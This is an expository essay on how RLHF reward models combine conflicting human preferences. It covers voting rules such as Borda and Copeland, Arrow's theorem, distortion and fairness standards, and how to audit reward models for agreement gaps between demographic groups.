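No set of three scores can reproduce the actual shares. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that training then finds the scores that fit those shares most closely in Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it is compared in the data.

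The trained model fits the labels most closely, but it does not have the highest accuracy. Across the three pairs, it predicts 67% of individual labels correctly, while a model that ranked blue first would predict 73%. Two auditors could therefore prefer different reward models if one compares them by loss and the other by pooled accuracy.

If the dataset contains no green responses, blue beats red by 60% to 40% and scores 0.41 higher, as in the 60/40 example. Including green puts red ahead, even though green is nobody's first choice and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The two people who prefer red rank green between the other colors, which puts red two places above blue. The three who prefer blue rank it only one place above red. Across all five people, that adds up to four places in red's favor and three in blue's.

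The result also depends on how much of the dataset is green, because the Borda count weights each comparison by how often the rival response appears. If red and blue are equally common, red wins whenever green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Such a small change was enough because that pair was already close to evenly split.

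Chatbots can easily produce this kind of imbalance, because they often write the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues note that such near-duplicates can change the learned scores even though they add almost no information about what people want. An auditor should check how many of the responses shown to labelers were versions of the same answer.

In the color example, red is arguably a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case that is harder to defend. Response A is worth 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B is worth 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C is worth 2 for everyone. A has the highest average value, 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of people prefer A to each of the others. The trained reward model still scores B highest, because B has the highest Borda count, helped by the 90% of people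 who prefer it to C.

### Whether mediocre responses win

Shirali and colleagues argue that training on conflicting labels promotes mediocre responses. In their example, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the last third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, while medium ones average 1, yet medium ones have the highest Borda count.

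The effect is tiny with the noisy choices they assume. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, which gives them a reward lead of about 0.01. If people always chose the summary they liked better, medium summaries would win two thirds of the comparisons and lead by 0.69. In that case, though, a majority would also prefer them to each alternative, so calling the result a failure means putting average benefit ahead of majority preference.

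The researchers found similar reversals in opinion data. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each answer, then ranked the answers as if they were chatbot responses. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. A moderate change in how often each answer was sampled also changed the Borda winner. These results make it plausible that real disagreements produce such reversals, but they are weaker evidence about reward models because respondents described their own plans and never compared the answers.

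### Where the theorem stops applying

Many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt. If a reward model could score every response independently, it would rank each pair as the majority of labelers did, because no third response could change the result. But a reward model calculates all its scores with the same parameters, so labels on one prompt affect scores on another. For example, it may learn from thousands of prompts that people like shorter responses, and then score shorter responses higher on other prompts.

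Votes can be combined across prompts as well as across people. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), a chatbot has three general strategies for answering, and the prompts take the place of voters. The strategy with the highest total benefit is not the best for any single prompt, and it loses the Borda count 3 points to 4.

Shared parameters can also make the ranking worse than a Borda count. If everyone prefers one response to another, an exact Borda count always scores the preferred response higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may be wrong for that pair. The proof constructs such cases but doesn't show how common they are.

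The theorem explains a tendency of reward models but doesn't predict every ranking. An auditor can use it to decide where to look, but has to read the model's scores to find out which responses the model ranks first.

### Perfect accuracy on merged labels

Merging labels before training changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that if the dataset's makers take a majority vote on each pair, training ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many of these votes each response wins. In the color example, blue wins both of its votes, so it comes first.

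Merging by average rating can give the opposite result. Suppose each person rates their first choice 3, their second 2 and their third 1. The averages are 2.4 for red, 2.2 for blue and 1.4 for green, so the merged label for red and blue says that red is better. The same five people can therefore produce different winners and very different accuracy figures:

| Labels used for training and testing | Top color | Accuracy |
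|---|---|---|
| Individual choices, all three colors | Red | 67% |
| Individual choices, red and blue only | Blue | 60% |
| Majority votes, all three colors | Blue | 100% |
| Average ratings, all three colors | Red | 100% |

A model trained on average ratings predicts every merged label and still ranks red above blue, even though three in five people prefer blue. Using majority votes avoids that problem here but doesn't help in the college-aid example. There, the merged label always marks the response without the grant information as better, so a model can score 100% while steering the chatbot toward the response with the lower average benefit.

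An auditor who reports accuracy on merged labels should therefore say how they were merged. When people have ranked several responses to the same prompt, as in OpenAI's study of its Model Spec, the auditor can also recalculate the Borda counts, leaving out one response at a time. If the order of the remaining responses often changes, the reward model's ranking depends heavily on which responses the developer sampled. Other voting rules behave differently in such cases, and choosing one requires deciding which failures matter most.

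### Why labelers may exaggerate

Labelers who understand the Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the color example, suppose two of the three people who prefer blue falsely claim to like green more than red. Red falls from 7 points to 5, green rises from 2 to 4, and blue wins with 6. These two people can still answer truthfully when comparing red and blue, because choosing green over red is enough to make their preference for blue over red look stronger than it is.

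Repeating questions won't reveal strategic labeling, because a labeler can give the same false answer every time. Pairs with one obviously better response are a more useful check, since everyone in the example actually prefers red to green. The auditor should look for labelers who fail such pairs mainly when the better response competes with one they favor, because random carelessness would not produce that pattern.

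Collecting ratings to measure average benefit makes exaggeration even easier. In the college-aid example, the high-income users could reverse the result by each claiming to lose more than 2.5 units instead of 1.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied a training method designed for labelers with diverse preferences. They found that a single strategic labeler could make the resulting chatbot almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the labeler claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The result is a worst case for that method and doesn't carry over directly to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

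They also prove that, with $k$ labelers, any method that prevents manipulation by making honesty always the best policy achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, by which such a method must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Methods that only approximately reward honesty can do better under additional assumptions.

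These results are mathematical and don't show how often labelers misreport. Paid labelers may have little reason to, since they rarely know how the developer will combine their answers and may not use the chatbot. The risk is greater when users or advocacy groups supply feedback on a product they care about. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that contributors can influence the result through which comparisons they submit as well as which answers they choose. People who want red to win could answer every question honestly but submit many more comparisons involving green.

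## Choosing a rule for conflicting preferences

In the color example, the same five people's labels made either red or blue the winner, depending on how the developer merged them. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, treats this as a general problem. A merged label is the output of a voting rule that somebody chose, so a reward model that agrees with merged labels follows that rule, even if the rule is a bad one. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) describes votes from which two common rules select different chatbot behaviors. A reward model's match with either result wouldn't show which behavior people prefer.

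An auditor who keeps every individual label but ranks reward models by pooled accuracy has still chosen majority rule, perhaps without noticing.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The best-known result in social choice theory is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy three particular conditions at once. The theorem applies when at least two labelers each rank three or more responses and the rule turns any set of such rankings into one collective ranking. The first condition, unanimity, is that if every labeler ranks one response above another, the collective ranking does too. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the collective order of two responses depends only on how the labelers order those two. The third is that no single labeler's ranking always prevails.

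The Borda count fails independence, since adding green changed the order of red and blue. Voting on each pair separately satisfies all three conditions, but the results may not form a ranking. If a third of labelers rank three responses X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. A reward model can't reproduce this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, because its numerical scores always have an order. Any way of turning all possible sets of rankings into scores must therefore violate one of Arrow's conditions, so an auditor can't fault a reward model merely for violating one.

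Arrow's theorem guarantees only that some set of rankings causes trouble. It doesn't show that conflicts are common or that all rules are equally bad. Suppose labelers disagree only about length, and each likes a response less the further it is from their own ideal length. With an odd number of labelers, majority votes then never form a cycle, and the winner is the favorite of the labeler with the median ideal. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, covers such "single-peaked" preferences as one way around the theorem. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, so this approach may apply to many contested pairs.

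Other ways around Arrow's theorem change the rule's input or output. The theorem covers rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that uses ratings of how much people like each response, provided those ratings are comparable between people. A rule can also output probabilities instead of a ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that only one such rule, the maximal lottery, meets a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions.

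A third option is to require only that the collective preference contain no cycles, leaving some pairs unranked. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) shows that a version of Ranked Pairs meets this requirement while respecting unanimity, giving nobody a veto, and satisfying a weaker form of independence. The rule accepts majority results from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle. But filling in the missing comparisons by chaining the others together can violate the weaker independence condition, so this option is less useful for a reward model that has to score everything.

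### Two conditions that standard training can fail

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) sets independence aside and tests two other conditions, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The second condition requires that if the majority preferences for all pairs form a single ranking, and the reward model can represent that ranking, training produces it.

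Ge and colleagues study the restricted reward models mentioned earlier, which use a weighted sum of fixed features. A developer gets such a model by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top. They prove that choosing the weights by minimizing a loss can violate both conditions. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge and exponential losses, and convex losses in general under mild assumptions.

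A numerical version of their counterexample shows how training can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose three responses have two features each, with values $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. 60% of labelers weight the features $(1, 1)$ and so rank the responses $a, b, c$. The other 40% weight them $(-1, 0.5)$ and rank the responses $c, b, a$. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward of $b$ is halfway between those of $a$ and $c$, so the weight on the second feature must be zero.

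We now add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of $c$ at $(-0.01, 0.02)$. Both groups prefer this copy to $c$, the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.02. The trained model ranks the copy below $c$ because it gives a positive weight to the first feature, where the copy is slightly worse, and almost no weight to the second, where the copy is better. The labels unanimously favor the copy over $c$, but the two responses differ so little that these labels barely change the weights.

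This failure of unanimity depends on restricting the model to fixed features. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even without that restriction, as it does in the colors example. The proof doesn't cover models whose features are also adjusted during training, which is how most developers train them.

Training on majority votes instead of individual labels restores the second condition but not the first. Ge and colleagues prove that with fixed features, no rule that uses only the majority result for each pair can guarantee unanimity. They construct a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, favoring responses that win the most majority votes and never reversing a unanimous preference. Reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss may be a smaller change that also works. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite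 a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that it can satisfy both conditions.

Unanimity and majority consistency both make useful audit tests. To test unanimity, the auditor collects pairs on which all labelers agree (70% of the pairs in the 60/40 example) and counts how often the reward model ranks the pair the other way. Those reversals are errors regardless of whose preferences count. Testing majority consistency requires several responses to the same prompt, and enough labelers comparing each pair to establish the majority preference.

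### How much benefit a rule can lose

Another way to judge a rule is by how much benefit people lose under it. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, measures this loss with a ratio called distortion. A rule's distortion is the highest average benefit any chatbot could provide divided by the average benefit of the chatbot the rule produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

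Some loss is unavoidable if each person supplies one comparison. Let benefits run from 0 to 1, and let $\eta$ again measure how consistently people choose the better response. No rule can then guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is 1.08 for $\eta = 1$ and 5 for $\eta = 10$. The proof constructs a population in which every comparison splits evenly. For $\eta = 10$, suppose 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few people with a strong preference choose almost perfectly consistently, while the many with a weak one choose almost at random, and the two effects cancel. The special response provides an average benefit of 0.048, five times that of any other, but the labels don't reveal which response it is.

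A maximal lottery achieves the lowest possible distortion. The upper limit given earlier for the Borda count is the square of that distortion, and when labelers are very consistent, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the lottery's.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make ordinary RLHF much worse. In one example, one response dominates the comparison data, but the starting model almost never writes it and the penalty keeps it rare. The chatbot has to choose between two other responses, whose scores mostly reflect how each did against the dominant one. It can end up with the far worse of the two, and the possible loss grows exponentially with $\eta$. An auditor should therefore check that the responses in the comparison data resemble those the chatbot produces.

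Distortion depends on average benefit, so a rule with low distortion can still serve a minority badly. Capping everyone's benefit at 1 also assumes that one person's best outcome matters as much as another's, which not everyone would accept.

### Standards an audit could adopt

For the 60/40 example, the table shows how often each group would get its preferred response if a developer applied each possible standard to the contested pairs.

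| Standard | Group A | Group B | All labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 70% | 88% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 70% | 88% |
| Proportional shares | 88% | 82% | 85.6% |
| Worst-off group | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Average benefit, if group B cares twice as much | 70% | 100% | 82% |
| Separate rewards for each group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Majority rule is easy to explain and counts every labeler equally. But losing an election is easier to accept if you can hope to win the next one, and here group B loses all 30 of the contested pairs in every hundred.

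The **average benefit** standard favors group B if its members care more than 1.5 times as much as group A's, since $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6$. It works well in the college-aid example, but auditors can't tell from ordinary preference labels whether a model meets it.

**Worst-off group.** A reward model can raise the lower group agreement rate to 85% by siding with group A on half of the contested pairs and with group B on the other half. This closes the agreement gap and costs 3 points of pooled accuracy. If group B's share of the labels is $b$, up to one half, and the share of contested pairs is $c$, the cost is

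$$c\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - b\right)$$

If group B is only 10% of people, the same even split loses 12 points. On half of the contested pairs, nine people in ten would get the response they reject. Whether that is fair depends on how much one thinks a small group's repeated losses should count.

Pooled accuracy can also exaggerate the loss, because it weights all contested pairs equally. Suppose each group cares three times as much about one half of the contested pairs as about the other, and the two groups favor opposite halves. If each group gets its way on the half it cares about more, everyone gets 75% of what they want, weighted by importance. Under majority rule, group A gets everything and group B gets nothing, for an average of 60%.

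In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turned this standard into a training method. They group labelers by their choices and train a reward model for each group. At every training step, they find the group with the lowest reward and adjust the chatbot to raise that reward.

Their evidence against using one reward model is striking. With GPT-4 simulating two groups of labelers, they varied the groups' shares of the training data:

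| Majority : minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

The last column follows from the published accuracies. An auditor who looked only at pooled accuracy would see 69% both for equal groups and for a 10:1 ratio. But at 10:1, the model's ranking contradicts the minority's preferences more often than it matches them.

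The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF helps is weaker. Chatbots trained with it beat an untrained chatbot in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60% by the minority's. Training on a single reward, with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority preferences, gave 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive movie reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can be both, so that experiment didn't test what happens when it's impossible to satisfy both groups.

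Reward models trained separately for each group have no shared zero point, so an arbitrary shift in one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. A model's rates of agreement with each group's labels do share a scale, but a group whose members disagree among themselves will have a low rate under any model.

Small groups are also a problem because a separate reward model learns only from its own group's labels. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the movie-review experiment and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly when that group supplied less than about 20% of the data. Their method learns a set of shared traits from everyone's labels and uses each group's own labels only to weight those traits. It improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. It should help if the minority weights the shared traits differently from other groups,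 but less if the minority cares about something that no other group's labels reflect.

**Lotteries.** A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability so that no other response or mixture of responses would win more than half of comparisons against it. In the three-way cycle, each response gets a probability of one third. When one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always selects that response, so group B's preferred response is never selected on the contested pairs.

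Small changes in the population can also change the result a lot. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three chatbots. English speakers prefer the first to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which 80% prefer the third to the first. The lottery always picks the first chatbot when 51% of the population speaks English, but picks the first and third about half the time each when that share is 49%.

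Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust" lottery that maximizes the win rate in the worst-off group. On a contested pair in the 60/40 example, it is a coin flip. They also applied it to LM Arena votes grouped by prompt language. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its probability over four models and had a higher win rate in the worst-off language group.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), by Xiao, Shi and colleagues, suggests that if 60% of people prefer one response, the chatbot should give it 60% of the time. This proportional rule protects minorities but conflicts with majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a family of rules for proportional alignment and finds that they meet pairwise majority consistency only in the limiting case. Random answers also seem odd for an individual user, who may get a different kind of reply each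 time for no apparent reason.

Weakening the drift penalty in the 60/40 example turned proportional shares into something close to majority rule, so the penalty affects which standard the chatbot follows. An auditor testing against a proportional or lottery standard therefore has to sample the chatbot's answers as well as read the reward model's scores.

**Acceptable responses.** An audit could count a ranking as a failure only if it puts a response that a group finds unacceptable above one that everyone accepts. If group B accepts group A's choice on two thirds of the contested pairs, a reward model that follows group A goes against group B's preference on 30% of all pairs but favors a response that group B finds unacceptable on only 10%. The Malaysian study suggests that such tolerance is common. But this standard can penalize tolerant people, because a group that objects to more responses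 gets its way more often. Audits should therefore use it alongside a comparison of preferences.

Learning a separate reward for each group allows groups to get different responses, which removes many conflicts. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports that separating preference groups during reward learning raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% in a controlled setting and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

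People belong to several groups at once, and training a separate model for every combination would take far too much data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single chatbot policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. They prove that it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but doubles if the smallest group is half the size. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a maximal lottery that chose among the coffees with the same probabilities for everyone.

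Group membership helps only if it predicts what people want, and the weak demographic effects found in labeling studies suggest it may not do so well. Brodkey and colleagues suggest using custom instructions, settings and memory, which may be more informative. Even then, separate rewards don't settle conflicts over what the chatbot should do for other people. If group A thinks nobody should get a certain answer, giving it only to group B still overrides group A's preference.

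### Why reward learning isn't an election

One reply to the social-choice objection is that its theorems describe a different problem. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and voters, and theorists usually assume each voter ranks every candidate. Labelers see only a few of the unlimited possible responses, and may not represent the people who will use the chatbot. The goal also differs, because a reward model must score responses that nobody has judged.

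Dai and Fleisig use these differences to adapt the theory. They divide reward learning into two problems, generalizing from labels to new responses and combining the preferences of people who disagree, and argue that researchers have worked almost entirely on the first. They also warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input can't work, since which conditions to require depends on the decision. The differences can also make the problem harder. In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, training can overrule a unanimous preference because it has to generalize from shared features.

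Xiao and colleagues defend current practice more directly, proving that RLHF respects majorities when each pair of responses has only one label, as is common. The share of labels favoring a response over any rival is then either 0 or 1. The Borda count averages these shares, so it equals the fraction of comparisons the response wins. The Copeland rule ranks responses by the same fraction, which puts a response that wins all its comparisons first. The result is therefore consistent with the Borda theorem.

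However, each of these "majorities" consists of one person. Suppose everyone prefers red to green, 60% of people prefer blue to red, and 60% prefer blue to green. If a different, randomly chosen labeler judges each pair, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time and blue wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each color wins once. Blue therefore comes first less often than red, although a majority prefers it to each of the other colors. A reward model also generalizes, so single labels on many similar pairs can act like several labels on one pair, and the difference between Borda and Copeland returns. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental", a result of the cost of collecting more labels.

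### Cycles and the case for Borda

Condorcet cycles are a problem for anyone who wants a reward model to follow the majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever no response beats all others by majority vote, a cycle must exist. Xiao and colleagues cite its finding that, even with three labelers, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. If three people rank responses at random, any three responses form a cycle about 5.6% of the time. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so they would produce between six and seven such cycles on average.

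Real preferences aren't random, and a cycle among poor responses hardly matters if everyone prefers some other response. But if the best responses form a cycle, which one ranks first is arbitrary, and a few new labels or a different sample of responses may change it. An auditor shouldn't penalize a reward model for ranking a different one of them first.

Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's loss beyond that of a perfect predictor has two parts. One comes from treating different responses as identical, and the other from cycles and similar patterns that no set of scores can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by making cycles more visible. In tests on three preference datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the lowest total loss, so some of a reward model's error may be impossible to remove by improving the model.

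The Borda count has its own advantages. It always produces a ranking, even when majority votes form a cycle, and it never gives first place to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. If it ranks the same response first for two separate groups of labelers, it will also rank that response first when their labels are combined, provided the same responses appear equally often in both groups' data. The Copeland rule lacks this property. The Borda count favors responses that many people rank fairly high, which is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer.

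These advantages give a developer reason to choose the Borda count deliberately and say so. They are weaker if the rule is an accidental result of the loss function, because the developer then probably hasn't checked for near-duplicate responses, which can change a Borda ranking.

### When some preferences should count more

All the standards so far start from people's preferences and mostly weigh them equally. But the preference of a nurse who knows the correct dose of a drug should probably count for more than that of someone guessing, and a student whose education depends on an answer has more at stake than a bored user. Some people may prefer jokes that demean a minority. A rule that counts this preference equally makes the minority's protection depend on how many people like such jokes.

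Weighting labels has abrupt effects under majority rule. In the 60/40 example, giving each group B label up to 1.5 times the weight of a group A label never changes the majority winner. Just above 1.5, group B wins every contested pair, so group A's agreement rate falls from 100% to 70% and group B's rises from 70% to 100%. An auditor who uses weights should therefore report how much the weights could change before the result changes.

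Preferences about what other people receive are a separate difficulty. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. According to the theorem, no rule that accepts all possible preferences can always follow unanimous preferences and also give each of two people the final say on at least one choice that concerns only them. The two requirements can conflict because people may care more about each other's private choices than about their own.

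Suppose one labeler wants nobody to get advice on contraception, and another wants the advice for personal use. Ordinary preference labels record each view as a choice between two responses, and both choices count equally. An auditor can ask labelers separately what they want for themselves and what they think others should receive, then give priority to what they want for themselves when the response affects only the user. But treating some matters as private is a moral decision that some labelers will reject.

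I would be much more cautious about discarding preferences as prejudiced or uninformed. Somebody has to make that judgment, and a developer could use it to remove inconvenient critics. It is safer to set limits on responses in advance, such as a ban on demeaning jokes, and apply them no matter who the labelers are.

### Whether preferences are the right standard

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences represent human values poorly. People often build preferences on the spot from several values, and sometimes those values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a comforting answer and a blunt one may regard neither as better overall, but a labeling form still records one as preferred. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected could agree on.

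This view is appealing in cases like a tutoring chatbot, where students may prefer responses that solve their homework for them. A reward model could predict this preference perfectly for every group, so the agreement gap would be zero, but the chatbot would still be a bad tutor. No rule for combining preferences can fix this, because the students don't disagree.

However, people also disagree about standards. Parents, teachers and students may have different ideas of a good tutor, and someone has to combine their views or choose between them. People may agree more readily on what a role requires than on particular responses. OpenAI's study gives this some support. It found high agreement on honesty and objectivity, but much less on political and sexual content.

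An audit can check the reward model against a written standard, with labelers judging whether each response meets it, and separately report how well the model's scores match people's preferences. If the scores follow the standard but conflict with most users' preferences, either the standard or the preferences may be at fault, and a single combined score would hide the conflict.

### Who may choose the rule

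The developer usually chooses the rule, often without realizing it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. The theory can help developers understand what each rule does, but it can't give a company the authority to impose one. Letting the public vote on the rule doesn't solve this problem, because someone must first choose a rule for that vote.

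Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) treats the problem as one of fairness. People will go on disagreeing about morality, so the aim should be principles they can all endorse. One way to look for such principles is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

In the 60/40 example, someone who might belong to either group would expect to get their preferred response 88% of the time under majority rule, but has a 40% chance of being in the group that gets it only 70% of the time. An even split guarantees 85%. A person who cares only about the expected figure would choose majority rule, while a fairly cautious one might give up 3 percentage points to avoid the risk. The thought experiment shows the tradeoff but doesn't settle which rule to choose, and the answer may depend on the subject. Many people would accept the risk for style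 but not for medical advice.

An auditor has no special authority to choose the rule either, and shouldn't present a favored one as a technical requirement. For a product used by the public, the developer should propose a rule and explain why, and people from the affected groups should be able to challenge it before the audit begins. The rule determines whether a model that always follows group A scores 100% or 70%, so a developer who could choose it afterward would have an incentive to pick the one that gives the higher score.

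## Scoring the reward model separately for each group

After choosing a reference population, a set of groups and a rule for conflicts, an auditor counts how often the reward model agrees with each group. The results are easy to misread because chance, disagreement within a group and differences in what people ask can all produce a gap in agreement between groups that the reward model serves equally well.

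### From ratings to an agreement gap

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, scored nine open reward models on PRISM, where people rated chatbots' answers to their own prompts. They first turned the ratings into pairs, so that four rated answers to one prompt make six pairs and two answers make one. For answers $i$ and $j$ to prompt $x$, the label of user $u$ is

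$$y_{u,x}^{(i,j)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \text{ rated } i \text{ above } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward model gets a label $\hat{y}$ in the same way from its own scores, and it agrees with the user when the two labels match. The group agreement rate is the share of matches among all $Z_s$ pairs from the users $U_s$ in group $s$:

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{1}{Z_s} \sum_{u \in U_s} \sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big[y_{u,x}^{(i,j)} = \hat{y}_{x}^{(i,j)}\big]$$

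The agreement gap is the largest difference between any two groups:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,t}\, |\alpha(s) - \alpha(t)|$$

Finally, a chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if the groups did not differ.

An auditor copying this procedure should change two details. The first formula treats a tie as a preference for answer $j$, so whether the reward model gets credit for a tied pair depends on the order in which the answers are listed. Dropping ties and reporting how many there were would be better. The second formula gives more weight to people who supplied more pairs. Averaging within each person first would count everyone equally.

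Li and colleagues also report gaps in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1. These gaps often look much larger (25.1 points instead of 14.9 in one case), mainly because the scale is twice as long.

### Nine reward models compared

The table gives the range of gaps across the nine models. The last column counts the models for which the test was significant at the 5% level.

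| Attribute | Groups | People in smallest group | Agreement gap (points) | Models with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |
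| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most, and suggest that this reflects where developers hire their labelers. That explanation is plausible, but their audit didn't include data on who labeled the training data.

The paper also notes that reward models built on the same language model can differ a lot. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B share a base model but learned from different preference data, and their location gaps are 8.1 and 5.1 points. Two GRM models learned from the same preference data but have different base models, and their gaps for marital status are 2.3 and 7.3 points. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, has the smallest age gap (1.0) but the largest religion gap (16.1), which gives little support to the paper's suggestion that larger models are fairer.

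### How large a gap chance produces

The agreement gap is the distance between the highest and lowest of several estimates, so it is almost never zero, even if the reward model agrees equally often with everyone. Suppose there are eight groups with 200 independent labels each, and the true agreement rate is 65% in every group. Each estimate then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

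The highest and lowest of eight such estimates differ by 2.85 standard errors on average, so the expected gap is about 9.6 points. With only two groups of the same size, it would be 3.8 points. Reducing the expected gap for eight groups to 3 points takes about 2,000 labels per group.

This makes it misleading to compare the religion gap directly with the gender gap. The ten religious groups include one with three Sikhs, one with five Hindus and one with six followers of folk religions, while two of the three gender groups have almost 700 people each. The published counts imply that the three Sikhs supplied only about 140 pairs in total. If the reward model agreed with each of the ten religious groups 65% of the time and every pair were independent, the expected religion gap would still be about 7 points.

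A gap means little on its own. RISE-Judge has a religion gap of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.22, so chance could easily explain it. FsfairX has a gap of 10.0 points with a p-value of about 0.00000005. The gap depends only on the two most extreme groups, which are often tiny, whereas the test uses all the groups and is most sensitive to differences between large ones. FsfairX may well treat Christians and non-religious people slightly differently, since those groups are large enough for the test to detect a small difference.

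An auditor should therefore report the gap along with each group's rate, margin of error, and number of people. It also helps to report the gap that chance would produce with groups of the same sizes, which the auditor can find by shuffling the group labels as before.

### Counting people instead of pairs

The calculations so far treat each pair as independent, and so does the test that Li and colleagues used. But PRISM participants supplied about 45 pairs each, and one person's pairs tend to resemble one another. The six pairs from a single prompt also overlap, because they come from only four ratings.

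Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two pairs from the same person. If individual agreement rates vary around the group's 65% with a standard deviation of 10 points, $\rho = 0.1^2/(0.65 \times 0.35) \approx 0.044$. With 45 pairs per person, the design effect is then about 2.9, which makes margins of error 1.7 times as wide and raises the religion gap expected from chance from 7 to about 12 points. The nine models' religion gaps average 11.6 points.

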